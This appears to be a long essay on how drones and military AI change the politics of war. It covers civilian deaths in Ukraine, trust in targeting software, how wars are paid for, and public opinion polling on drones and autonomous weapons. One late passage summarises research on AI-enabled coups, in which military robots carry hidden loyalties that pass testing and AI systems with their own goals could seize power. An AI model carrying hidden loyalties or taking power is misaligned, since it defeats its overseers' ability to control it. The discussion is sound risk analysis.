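The machines most dangerous to civilians near the front in Ukraine are remotely piloted, and the pilot usually sees the target through a camera. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine counts only deaths and injuries it can verify. Its report *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026) gives the annual figures for short-range drones, and *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) gives those for October.

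| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Injured | Killed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 19 |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | 48 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 68 |

On 25 December 2025 a drone hit a car carrying volunteers who were evacuating people from Kostiantynivka, killing one of them. Earlier that month another drone killed a woman and injured her two adult children in Russian-occupied Horlivka. Danielle Bell, who heads the UN mission, said that short-range drones had made many areas near the front effectively uninhabitable. The people who remain are often old. People aged 60 and over make up a quarter of Ukraine's population but were more than 45% of the civilians killed in frontline areas in 2025.

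The number of drone flights is not public, so we cannot tell whether each flight became more or less dangerous to civilians. If the two armies flew three times as many drones in 2025 as in 2024, each flight killed slightly fewer civilians on average. A good camera does not protect civilians from a pilot who mistakes them for soldiers or means to hit them.

The war also does not fit Shaw's pattern, because Russia did not make its soldiers safer at the expense of Ukrainian civilians. More of its soldiers were dying too. Short-range drones increased the danger to both soldiers and civilians, but they accounted for only 19% of civilian casualties in October 2026. Long-range missiles and drones accounted for 55%, and glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance, for 18%. *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026) reports that all weapons together killed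 2,957 civilians in the first ten months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025. Launching bombs and missiles from far away keeps Russian aircrews out of reach, which is closer to what Shaw described.

### Do officers trust the software?

Many critics of AI targeting tools fear automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough thought. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that human approval could become a formality. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, published online 2 July 2026) found the opposite tendency among Israeli military personnel. Its 2,015 participants made strike decisions in two experiments using a close replica of a real targeting tool. They trusted recommendations from human analysts more than the same kind of recommendation from AI, especially when a strike threatened many civilians.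 This aversion to AI shrank when the tool displayed some of the data behind its advice, and *Black Box Warfare* reports that people then weighed the advice more thoughtfully.

This is better evidence than most, because the participants had military experience and the tool resembled a real one. It suggests that officers don't automatically defer to a machine, and that the design of the screen affects what they do. But the participants knew that nobody would die, and no commander was waiting for an answer. Noah Sylvia of the British think tank RUSI said in its *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster war had put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly". If the 20-second approvals that journalists reported from Gaza happened, they happened under that kind of pressure and soon after a massacre. According to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security, participants who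 felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, and such feelings would be stronger in a real war.

Even lasting distrust of the software would not necessarily reduce the number of strikes. Suppose officers approve 50% of the targets that human analysts propose and 40% of those that software proposes. If analysts propose 10 targets a day and the software proposes 100, officers approve 5 of the analysts' targets and 40 of the software's, eight times as many. Showing officers an explanation of why the software chose a target could raise that number further, whether or not the data behind the explanation are right.

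### The same war without AI

The Iran war cannot be rerun with human analysts choosing every target, and comparing one war with another mixes the effect of the software with differences in terrain, enemy, goals and rules. The closest substitute is to study one place before and after AI arrived. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Namir Shabibi examined American strikes in Somalia around the time the Pentagon introduced Project Maven, its early effort to analyse drone footage with AI. Civilian harm increased, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it.

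The increase in civilian deaths is evidence against the claim that AI made the strikes safer, but it does not show that AI caused the increase. Project Maven began in 2017. In March of that year, the Trump administration loosened the rules for attacks in Somalia, and the number of strikes rose. Looser rules could have increased civilian deaths without any new software.

Undercounting distorts the comparison further and tends to make the faster campaign look better. Armies can announce the number of their attacks the same day, while investigators may need months to confirm each death. Suppose a group has enough staff to verify 100 deaths a month. In one month, a slow campaign makes 1,000 attacks and kills 100 civilians, and the group confirms every death. A fast campaign makes 3,000 equally deadly attacks in a month and kills 300 civilians, but the group still confirms only 100. The fast campaign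 then appears to kill one civilian for every 30 attacks instead of one for every 10, and an army could present it as three times as precise.

Counts of civilian deaths depend as much on investigators' access as on their staffing. In October 2026 the UN mission verified 12 civilian deaths in the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupies. Russian authorities reported at least 90 there, most of which the mission could not check. Comparing verified deaths on the two sides of the front would therefore make Ukraine's weapons look less dangerous to civilians than they may be. Reported deaths can also be too high, because a government under attack has reasons to exaggerate its civilian losses or to list fighters as civilians.

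A targeting tool's mistakes can also distort the count of civilian deaths. If the tool labels a man as a fighter and a strike kills him, the army may record a dead fighter, because that was the reason for the attack. If the label was wrong, a civilian death is missing from the records and the tool looks accurate. Investigators can find the error only if they start with evidence about the man's life rather than the target file.

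The armed forces could make a much better comparison. They know which targets came from software and which from analysts, and they could have the same investigators examine a random sample of each from the same weeks of the same campaign. That would take staff, and Central Command, which runs the war on Iran, has cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

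## Taxes, debt, prices and the bargain over military service

When few of a country's own soldiers die, the main cost of war for most of its citizens is financial. It can take the form of taxes, public debt or higher prices, each of which falls on different people. A government that needs fewer soldiers may also feel it owes its citizens less in return for fighting.

### War at a discount

In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), the political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues that voters in a rich democracy can want more war than is good for their country. The voter with the median income, who earns more than half of the population and less than the other half, earns less than the average because a few very high incomes pull the average up. Even under a flat tax, which takes the same percentage from everyone, this voter pays less than an equal share of the military budget but gets the same protection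 as everyone else. The median voter therefore tends to want more of that protection than if everyone paid an equal share.

The rich can pay a larger share of the taxes for a war, but they cannot serve in a draft on everyone else's behalf. Machines shift the burden of war from service to taxes, so Caverley expects the median voter to prefer them to soldiers. The result is moral hazard, in which people take more risks because someone else will cover part of the loss. In Holland's interview *Does Rising Inequality Make a Democracy More Warlike?* (2014), Caverley called this kind of war "an exercise in check-writing rather than social mobilization" and estimated that the richest fifth of Americans pay 60% to 65% of the cost of the federal government.

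Suppose a country has five citizens and can fight a war entirely with machines for $24,000. Victory would be worth $3,000 to each citizen, or $15,000 to all five, so the country as a whole would lose $9,000. The table shows what each citizen would pay under three ways of raising the money.

| Citizen's income | Everyone pays the same | 8% of all income | 15% of income above $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
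| $20,000 | $4,800 | $1,600 | $0 |
| $30,000 | $4,800 | $2,400 | $0 |
| $40,000 (median) | $4,800 | $3,200 | $1,500 |
| $60,000 | $4,800 | $4,800 | $4,500 |
| $150,000 | $4,800 | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| Citizens who gain from the war | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If all five pay the same, none of them wants the war. Under the last schedule, a majority gains from a war that makes the country poorer.

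Now suppose the country could fight the same war with drafted soldiers. Pay and equipment would cost $8,000, which a 5% tax on income above $30,000 would cover, but each citizen would pay $2,800 to avoid the risk of a call-up. The total burden is $22,000, less than the $24,000 for machines. But the median citizen would bear $500 in tax and $2,800 in draft risk, which is more than victory is worth, and only two of the five would support the war. A majority supports the war when machines fight it because the median citizen then bears a smaller burden, even though the total is higher.

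At a price of $1,500, the median citizen would accept a war with only slightly better than an even chance of victory. Caverley uses this to explain why rich democracies fight guerrillas with bombs, although controlling a population usually takes many soldiers. Caverley's *Becoming a Normal Democracy* (2011) applies the explanation to Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon. Israel's civilian leaders announced ambitious aims but would not send the ground troops needed to achieve them, and they understood the trade-off. The United States sent more troops to Iraq in the "surge" of 2007, but personnel rose by only 28%, while the number of munitions dropped from aircraft rose by 746%.

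### Do voters really want cheap wars?

Caverley's survey evidence fits the theory. In 37 democracies, poorer people were more likely to want higher military spending. Poorer respondents in the United States and Israel were also more willing to use force. Democracies whose militaries relied heavily on equipment were more likely than others to try to change the status quo by force, while dictatorships with similar militaries were not.

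But Caverley also told Holland that one of the best predictors of wanting more defence spending was wanting more spending on education, health care and roads. This could be because people with small tax bills want more of everything, as the theory implies, or because some people simply like government spending. The second explanation doesn't account as well for the findings on the use of force.

Lake, Coyne and colleagues (2016) debated Caverley's book with him in an online roundtable. Lake doubted that the median voter gets much of a discount, since sales and payroll taxes fall heavily on people with modest incomes. He also pointed out that the theory predicts other government spending poorly and asked why war should be different. Caverley answered that voters may see defence as a kind of insurance, which the middle class supports more readily than payments to the poor.

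Elizabeth Saunders distinguished two versions of the theory. Voters who pay little for war might demand more of it, or they might only stop objecting when a leader wants to fight. Saunders found the second more plausible because most voters don't follow foreign policy closely. Caverley accepted that voters seldom start wars but replied that leaders still need their consent, which becomes easier to get as the cost to voters falls. Under either version, a government with many machines could go to war more easily, but only under the first would voters be the ones pushing for it.

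Companies can also drive the purchase of machines. Christopher Coyne cited the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone. The Air Force wanted to stop buying one version of it, but the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, used its political connections to keep production going.

### How borrowing hides the bill

The United States has borrowed for its recent wars, whereas Caverley's example voter knows what a war costs and pays for it at once. As Tankel explains in *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of the political scientist Sarah Kreps's book *Taxing Wars*, the Bush administration cut taxes while fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq and paid for both wars with debt. Kreps calls such conflicts "hide-and-seek" wars. In the Second World War, Americans accepted heavy taxes because the danger seemed great and the aims were clear. Since then the country has fought limited wars, and voters who already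 pay for a welfare state have been less willing to accept higher taxes for these wars.

In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Debt Finance Leads to War and Defense Spending* (2018), Kreps said that President Johnson delayed a tax to pay for the Vietnam War because he feared that voters who saw the war's cost would turn against it and look harder at his social programmes. Congress passed the tax in 1968, and it was the last American war tax.

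*Borrowing Support for War* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2017) tested whether voters react as Johnson feared. In survey experiments in the United States and Britain, some people read about a war funded from the government's existing budget and borrowing, while others read about a war for which the government would introduce a war tax. The blog Daily Kos reports the sample and effect sizes in *When people have to pay a discrete tax to fund it*.

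| Experiment | Change | Fall in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2,500 people | War tax | 10 |
| – war for the national interest | War tax | 8 |
| – war with mixed aims | War tax | 9 |
| – war to promote values | War tax | 12 |
| Britain, 2,122 people | War tax | 12 |
| Follow-up, United States | War tax | 12 |
| Follow-up, United States | Casualties | 20 |

When the war would defend a key ally, the tax reduced support from 51.7% to 43.6%. The effect held across parties. Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War* puts the average drop at 11 points and the largest at 16, the figure Kreps gave in the interview. The comparison with casualties depends on how many deaths and how large a tax the scenario describes, so it does not show that deaths always matter more. The wars were hypothetical, as in the draft experiments, and nobody had to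 pay the tax.

Another pair of American survey experiments found that a broad tax reduced support for war, but a tax on the wealthy did not. Caverley would predict this, although self-interest alone did not explain who changed their minds, and party loyalty also played a part.

Borrowing makes the cost of a war almost invisible to households. The Pentagon put the cost of the Iran war at around $44 billion by late September 2026, or about $325 for each of roughly 135 million American households. If the government borrows the money at 4.5%, the first year's interest comes to about $15 per household, and the war does not appear on any tax form.

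The War Prevention Initiative summarises research finding that wars funded through general public debt tend to leave a country more unequal, particularly when governments also cut taxes or rely on indirect ones such as sales tax. Taxpayers then pay interest to the people who own the debt, who are mostly better off. Direct taxes, and bond campaigns aimed at people with low and middle incomes, have instead reduced inequality.

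Matt DiGiuseppe told the Niskanen Center that, in data from 1980 into the 2000s, countries spent more on their militaries when borrowing became easier and less when it became harder. But worldwide access to credit has grown without a matching rise in military spending. Voters can still care about a war funded by debt. In the roundtable on *Taxing Wars*, Anthony Dworkin noted that the Iraq war, which the US government funded by borrowing, did much to help Barack Obama win the presidency in 2008.

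### Paying for drones and autonomous weapons

The United States plans to buy automated weapons on a much larger scale. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked for $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. That is more than the Pentagon's estimate of what the Iran war had cost by late September. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring this work together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders set deadlines for it two months after the proposal. The $50 billion covers many kinds of machine, so it does not show how much would go to weapons that choose their own targets.

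Hegseth wants the money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. The government spends more than it collects, so it would have to borrow the money unless Congress also raised taxes or cut other spending.

The Senate Appropriations Committee wants to pay for drones differently, through the yearly defence budget. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion in all. It adds $92 billion to the president's request for priorities that include munitions, drones and defences against drones, and it warns that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not be enough. Under a yearly budget, Congress could cut the programme each year, but voters would not have a separate tax to object to.

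### Fuel prices and inflation in 2026

Higher prices have cost American households more than the military operations in Iran have. *Retail price impacts from the Iran war are uneven but add up* (Bussewitz, Grantham-Philips and colleagues, 2026) reports average fuel prices per gallon from the motoring organisation AAA.

| Fuel | Before the war | Peak | 16 October 2026 | Increase since before the war |
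|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular petrol | $2.98 | $4.56 (May) | $4.33 | 45% |
| Diesel | $3.76 | $6.53 (September) | $6.33 | 68% |

Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's Analytics, estimated in mid-October that the war had cost the average American household almost $2,000. Energy accounted for $1,100, higher interest rates for $540 and military costs for $360. The energy cost was growing by $50 a week. Many companies had absorbed part of their higher costs, so not all shop prices had risen, but a jump in wholesale prices in September suggested more increases might follow.

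A separate estimate, in Hanauer's *Trump's Invasion of Iran Could Cost You Thousands* (2026), puts the extra cost of petrol and diesel at $103 billion by late September, or about $750 per household. Hanauer opposes the war and runs the research group that made the estimate, but the group used government energy data. Zandi's larger figure covers more kinds of energy and about two more weeks.

Both estimates are averages, so they do not show which households lost most. Poorer households almost certainly lost a larger share of their income, because fuel spending rises more slowly than income. If a household on $40,000 a year pays $900 more for fuel and one on $200,000 pays $1,800 more, the first loses 2.25% of its income and the second 0.9%. Diesel also fuels the transport of most food to shops, and poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on food. Higher interest rates hurt people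 who carry credit-card debt or need a new mortgage, while people with savings may gain from them.

Lower-income households may also worry more about future prices. In *Consumer Vibe Check*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Kim and Sung (2026) studied surveys from 2013 to 2025. When people raised their forecasts for petrol prices, they also expected higher inflation in general, and the link was strongest among people with less income and schooling. When people lowered their petrol forecasts, their inflation forecasts hardly changed.

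Higher fuel prices could cancel the discount in Caverley's model. If the war fought with machines also added $1,600 to every citizen's bills in the five-citizen country, the median citizen would pay $3,100 in total for a victory worth $3,000, and support would fall from three citizens to two. The increase would take 8% of the poorest citizen's income and about 1% of the richest's. But support would fall only if voters foresaw the increase, and few people can predict the price of oil when a war begins.

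During the Vietnam War, Americans noticed inflation but were more troubled by deaths. A 1967 Harris poll that Caverley cites found that 44% thought the war had affected their lives. Of those, 32% mentioned inflation and 25% mentioned casualties. When the poll asked what troubled people most about the war, 31% named casualties or killing and 7% named its rising cost.

### Conscription and taxes on the rich

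Governments have sometimes taxed the rich heavily to pay for war, mostly when they were also drafting millions of men. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2010) argue that mass mobilisation created a demand to share the burden more fairly. Because the state was taking young men's labour and sometimes their lives, it could also justify taking more of rich people's money. The top American income-tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and reached 94% in 1944.

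EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, explains that this argument lost force as memories of the world wars faded. It also reports that they found little evidence that democracy by itself led to high taxes on the rich. This is a problem for Caverley, whose median voter gets a discount only if the rich pay more. If mass armies helped create that discount, replacing soldiers with machines could gradually remove it, and ordinary voters would then pay more of the cost of war.

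War does not always raise taxes on the rich, even when the poor do the fighting. Using data from up to 18 countries, Dorr and Shin (2020) found in *War, inequality, and taxation* that mass warfare increased the burden on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it. Most of the evidence comes from comparing countries in the two world wars. Those wars also required enormous sums of money, so it is hard to tell how much of any tax increase on the rich came from demands for fairness and how much from the need for revenue.

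In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), the political scientist Margaret Levi argues that citizens agree to serve when they think the government keeps its promises and other people are doing their share. In the First World War, many French-speaking Canadians resisted conscription, partly because they thought the government had broken its promises to them. In the American Civil War, men drafted by the Union could at first pay $300 to stay at home. This caused so much anger that Congress largely abolished the payment in 1864.

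Together, these studies describe a bargain in which people can demand something from the state because it needs them to fight. The bargain is relatively recent and was strongest in the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth. Needing soldiers does not always lead a state to make this bargain. North Korea conscripts men for up to ten years and gives them no say in government. Russia recruits volunteers individually with bonuses, so they can ask for more money but not for more rights.

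### What happens when a state needs fewer soldiers

Automated fighting weakens the bargain because a government has less reason to satisfy people whose service it does not need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument beyond war. It describes how states depend on their citizens to pay taxes, serve in the security forces and run the legal system. If AI took over much of this work, a government could collect its revenue from AI companies and enforce its will with machines. It would then lose much of its incentive to educate people or listen to them, even if nobody had planned this.

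Their comparison is with rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil and so need little tax from their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, makes the same comparison but overstates it by describing most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend oil money on public jobs and subsidies. The comparison works better for political power, since Saudi and Omani citizens have little say in how they are governed. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, but it was already one when it found the oil.

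Citizens would also lose a more direct form of power, soldiers' ability to refuse orders. In April 1961 a group of French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. Refusal does not always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him and sent the soldiers in.

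A coup now needs many people to take part, or at least to stand aside. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that a leader with advanced AI systems loyal to them alone would need very few. Developers could also build a secret loyalty into military robots that would still pass every official test. They conclude that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

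This warning is about future systems and does not yet describe the armies of 2026. Ukraine and Russia still need hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and machines depend on people to build, launch and repair them. Those people can refuse too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google did not renew the contract. But a few engineers are easier to replace than an army, and the Pentagon found other companies to continue the project.

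Costa Rica is a better reason to doubt that democracy depends on a government's need for soldiers. It abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has remained a democracy since. Elections, courts and a free press can evidently hold a government to account without the threat of mutiny. However, Costa Rica's leaders also lack an army they could use against voters, which a government with loyal fighting machines would have.

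A leader who staged a coup with AI might soon lose control of the AI. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a post about a report on the subject, argued that a coup would make it easier for AI systems with goals of their own to seize power. The leader would have to trust the machines to carry out the coup and could no longer easily use people to keep them in check. This risk might deter a careful leader, but it would not help anyone else if the leader went ahead.

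Davidson and colleagues want developers to build military AI that refuses to help with a coup, and want outsiders to test it for hidden loyalties. Such a refusal could be more reliable than a soldier's conscience, since it would apply to every machine and would not weaken under threats. But a plotter has to win over many soldiers who each decide separately, while one update could make all the machines that share the same software support a coup. The safeguard therefore depends on how many people have to approve each software change.

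## Public support for force when a country's own soldiers are safe

Voters who face no draft and pay no war tax may still turn against a war because soldiers die in it. Many writers on drones therefore expect safer fighting to make war more popular. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, by the political scientists Walsh and Schulzke (2018), quotes the military technology writer Peter Singer, who argues that politicians who can avoid "the political consequences of the condolence letter" will treat war less seriously. Researchers have tested the idea by changing the weapon in fictional scenarios and found a modest effect that may disappear under a stricter design. The war on Iran was a real-world test, and no poll found majority support for the war.

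### Drones, aircraft and ground troops

Walsh and Schulzke asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to imagine that they were the secretary of defence and to choose between two proposed attacks in each of five pairs. A computer set the features of each attack at random, including the weapon, the aim, the chance of success and the likelihood of civilian casualties. This design, which political scientists call a conjoint experiment, measures the effect of every feature on the same scale. An average attack is chosen half the time, and the table shows how many percentage points each feature adds to or subtracts from that chance.

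| Change in the proposed attack | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops instead of a drone | −7.3 | −9.1 | −10.1 |
| Crewed aircraft instead of a drone | −1.4 | +1.6 | −5.2 |
| High instead of low likelihood of civilian casualties | −15.9 | −20.1 | −8.9 |
| High instead of low chance of success | +18.3 | +15.8 | +25.4 |
| Protecting oil shipments instead of fighting terrorism | −10.9 | −12.0 | −13.6 |

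The differences in support between drones and crewed aircraft are too small to be statistically significant. Using ground troops reduced support for an attack, but a high risk to civilians reduced it about twice as much. Ground troops reduced support more within each party than in the whole sample, which suggests that the roughly 200 people who belonged to neither party hardly distinguished between drones and soldiers.

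Walsh and Schulzke deliberately left soldiers' deaths off the list of features because drones would always have come with zero deaths, and people might have noticed the pattern and chosen by it alone. The penalty for ground troops is therefore only an indirect measure of concern for soldiers. After making their choices, people were asked how likely each kind of attack was to cause American casualties. They rated crewed aircraft as clearly riskier than drones, yet they had supported both about equally. If safety were the main reason for preferring drones, crewed aircraft should have had less support.

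In a second experiment, the same number of Americans read a more detailed mock news story about a planned US attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen by drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. The drone story said that no American would be at risk. Support was high in all three groups. After adjustment for party, age and other characteristics, the odds of a higher rating were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones. If 40% of those who read about drones had chosen the highest rating, for example, about 32% of those who read about paratroopers would have done so. A repeat with 1,202 paid online workers found a slightly larger difference. Readers expected more American casualties in the paratrooper attack, but they thought all three attacks were about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians.

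Critics of drones also fear that moral hazard will lead voters to choose war even when something else would work. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a story about militants threatening a bridge in Iraq. Some people read that other options, such as sending weapons to the Iraqi troops, were likely to work, and others read that they were not. A good alternative reduced support for every kind of attack, and the chance of supporting a drone strike fell nearly as much as it did for a ground attack. This is evidence against the strongest version of the fear. But Walsh and Schulzke told everyone plainly that an alternative existed, and governments that want a war seldom tell voters this.

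### What a weapon tells people about a war

The stories about Yemen differed in more than the danger to Americans. Readers told that a president is sending paratroopers may imagine a long war, while those told about drones may imagine a quick strike. Their answers could then reflect the kind of war they imagined rather than concern for soldiers. McDonald and Walsh (2020) point out in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* that leaders may choose drones where ground forces would be in unusual danger. Readers would then also learn something about the conflict from the choice of a drone.

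Three experiments replicated and extended Walsh and Schulzke's design, but this time readers were told that the weather had determined whether the United States would use drones or ground troops. The weather has nothing to do with how dangerous or important a mission is, so readers could no longer infer either from the choice of weapon. Support for the attack was then about the same whichever weapon they read about. Walsh co-wrote the new study too, so he was correcting his own earlier result.

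The correction does not prove that soldiers' safety is irrelevant. The original difference was modest, and a small effect is easy to miss. *Prone to Drone*, a Purdue University dissertation, also found an effect. Its experiments varied the amount and type of risk, and people saw drones as less risky than ground forces and supported military action more as a result.

Real presidents don't choose weapons based on the weather, and voters may take a drone strike as a sign that a war will stay small. If they do, a president who uses drones benefits from that belief whether or not it is true. McDonald and Walsh's result suggests that the benefit comes partly from the expectation of a limited war, which strikes by crewed aircraft and missiles can also create.

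### Concern for foreign civilians

In an earlier experiment, Walsh asked 1,248 Americans, recruited online, about strikes on terrorist camps in Yemen. Support was highest for a drone strike that would probably succeed and would kill no Americans or civilians. It fell a little if the strike was unlikely to succeed, further if the attack was a raid with about 25 American casualties, and most if a drone strike would kill civilians. Walsh concluded that people valued foreign civilians' lives at least as much as those of American troops. The results support this only if respondents imagined similar numbers of deaths in both cases. In another experiment that Walsh and Schulzke describe, most people said, when asked directly, that avoiding military casualties mattered more than avoiding civilian ones.

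Precise weapons may make the public less forgiving of mistakes. In another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, some people read that only 3% of those killed in similar drone strikes had been civilians. Others read about less accurate bombing, in which 35% or 50% had been civilians. Everyone then learned that the attack had killed civilians. Satisfaction with the plan fell by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale among people who had expected precision, and hardly changed among the others. The first group also wanted to pay the victims' families about $30,000, roughly $3,000 more than those who had read about less accurate bombing. When the equally precise weapon was a crewed aircraft, people wanted to pay about $27,000. Even a slight risk to a crew seems to have made people less generous to the victims.

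Public support also depends on how an attack is planned. In Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, support fell more when commanders doubted that they could avoid civilians than when the target group did not directly threaten the United States. Support also fell when the attack clearly broke international law, but a statement that experts disagreed about the law had no consistent effect. Real legal disputes usually look more like expert disagreement than a clear violation.

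Newer research has found similar concern for civilians. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, ran a conjoint experiment with 1,046 American adults in January 2023. The expected number of civilian casualties influenced support for a strike more than any other factor tested. But respondents also strongly preferred some weapons to others, regardless of the results. They liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often chose a weapon they found more acceptable over one that would work better or kill fewer people.

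A weapon's category can affect public opinion even when its effects are the same as another weapon's. The experiment did not include drones or autonomous weapons, but if the public comes to see autonomous weapons as a separate category, as it does chemical weapons, a government might lose support by using them even if they killed fewer civilians.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

In the largest recent survey, conducted in January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries about six military uses of AI. These ranged from software that advises on tasks that involve no killing to a weapon that kills without human control. Support was lower for uses that involved killing, and it fell as the machine took over more of the decision. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country.

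But most people did not reject military AI as such. Those who thought AI was generally beneficial were much more likely to support it, and this belief was more closely linked to support than hawkish views on foreign policy were. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI also supported its military use more, perhaps because they thought it would be dangerous for their country to fall behind. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive. The survey shows which attitudes go together, but not whether one causes another.

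Experiments also suggest that opposition to autonomous weapons depends on the circumstances. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran the same experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries responded to the risk in similar ways, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than elsewhere. Most earlier experiments surveyed only Americans and often used terrorist targets, which could have made the weapons look more popular than they were. These results make that bias seem less likely.

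Autonomy may also change whom people hold responsible. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative sample of Americans, varying how much of an attack the human or the machine controlled. More autonomy hardly changed whether people thought the system would work reliably, but it reduced the kind of trust they would place in another person. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone's operator less if the machine had more control.

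It is reasonable to blame an operator less for a decision that a machine made. Democratic accountability depends on where the rest of the blame goes. Voters could blame the commander who released the weapon or the politicians who bought it, which would put more pressure on the people with the most power. They could also treat the deaths as a malfunction for which nobody is responsible. The experiment measured blame for the operator, so it cannot show which is more likely.

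Zwald and colleagues relate their results to the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war that protects people under the "dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty applies. Campaigners have argued that public opposition to autonomous weapons is therefore a legal reason to ban them. The survey of nine countries gives them some support, since fully autonomous killing ranked last in every country. But if public opinion depends on the weapons' error rate, it would be a weaker basis for a permanent ban.

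### Whether leaders react as voters do

The officials who order air strikes may also react differently when a machine is lost. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this with wargames in which national security professionals managed versions of the same crisis. In some versions the enemy shot down a drone, and in others it shot down an aircraft with a crew. Players who had lost only a drone retaliated less forcefully, which Lin-Greenberg calls "remote-controlled restraint". Losing a drone is less serious than losing a crew and causes less anger, so leaders feel less need to hit back.

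A real crisis followed the same pattern. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared air strikes and then called them off, saying the likely deaths were "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". That December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the Iranian-backed militia it blamed, and within a week it had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The contractor's death does not fully explain the escalation, because other things had also changed by then, including attacks by protesters on the US embassy in Baghdad.

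Drones could make leaders quicker to start an operation but slower to escalate it. A government might send a drone where it would not risk a pilot, and the other side might be more willing to shoot it down because no one is aboard. If both sides then treat the loss as unimportant, the incident ends there. The overall effect on the likelihood of war depends on how many extra incidents occur and how many of them escalate. A wargame that begins after the aircraft is lost cannot measure how many extra incidents there would be.

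Public opinion can also affect what leaders and officers decide. Allison and colleagues cite another study by Lin-Greenberg, in which public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force, and one by Chu and Recchia, in which seeing opinion data changed the views of high-level politicians.

### Polling on the Iran war

The Iran war suggests that few American deaths are not enough to make a war popular in the United States. In its first two months, 13 Americans died in the fighting or on operations. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026), a University of Maryland review of American polling, looks for the surge of approval that presidents often get in a crisis. Jimmy Carter's approval rose by 26 points after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, and George W. Bush's rose by 39 points after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trump's approval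 fell from 41% just before the Iran war to 39% by the April ceasefire.

| Poll | When | What it asked about | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 28 February – 2 March | "Current U.S. military action" | 50% |
| CNN | 28 February – 1 March | The decision to take military action | 41% |
| Marist | 2–4 March | Military action | 44% |
| Quinnipiac | Early March | Military action | 40% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 27–29 March | Military strikes | 35% |
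| YouGov | Late April | The war with Iran | 31% |
| Quinnipiac | Late July | Military action | 30% |

Part of the decline in the table could come from wording, since YouGov was the only firm to call the conflict a war in its regular question and it found the least support. But support also fell ten points between the two Quinnipiac polls, which used the same question. Israel National News' *New poll* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from late July in which one American in three supported the war.

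In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey of 2,156 adults, conducted from 10 to 21 July 2026, 68% said that the Iran war had not been worth its costs to the United States, and 31% said that it had (Smeltz and El Baz, 2026, *7 in 10 Americans Say Iran War Not Worth Fighting*). Eighteen Americans had died in the war by the end of that month. In 2012, after nearly 4,500 American deaths, 67% had said that the Iraq war was not worth its costs. If opinion followed Mueller's logarithmic formula and the two wars had started out equally popular, the Iran war should have been about 36 points more popular than the Iraq war, but Americans judged them almost identically.

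### Why so few Americans supported it

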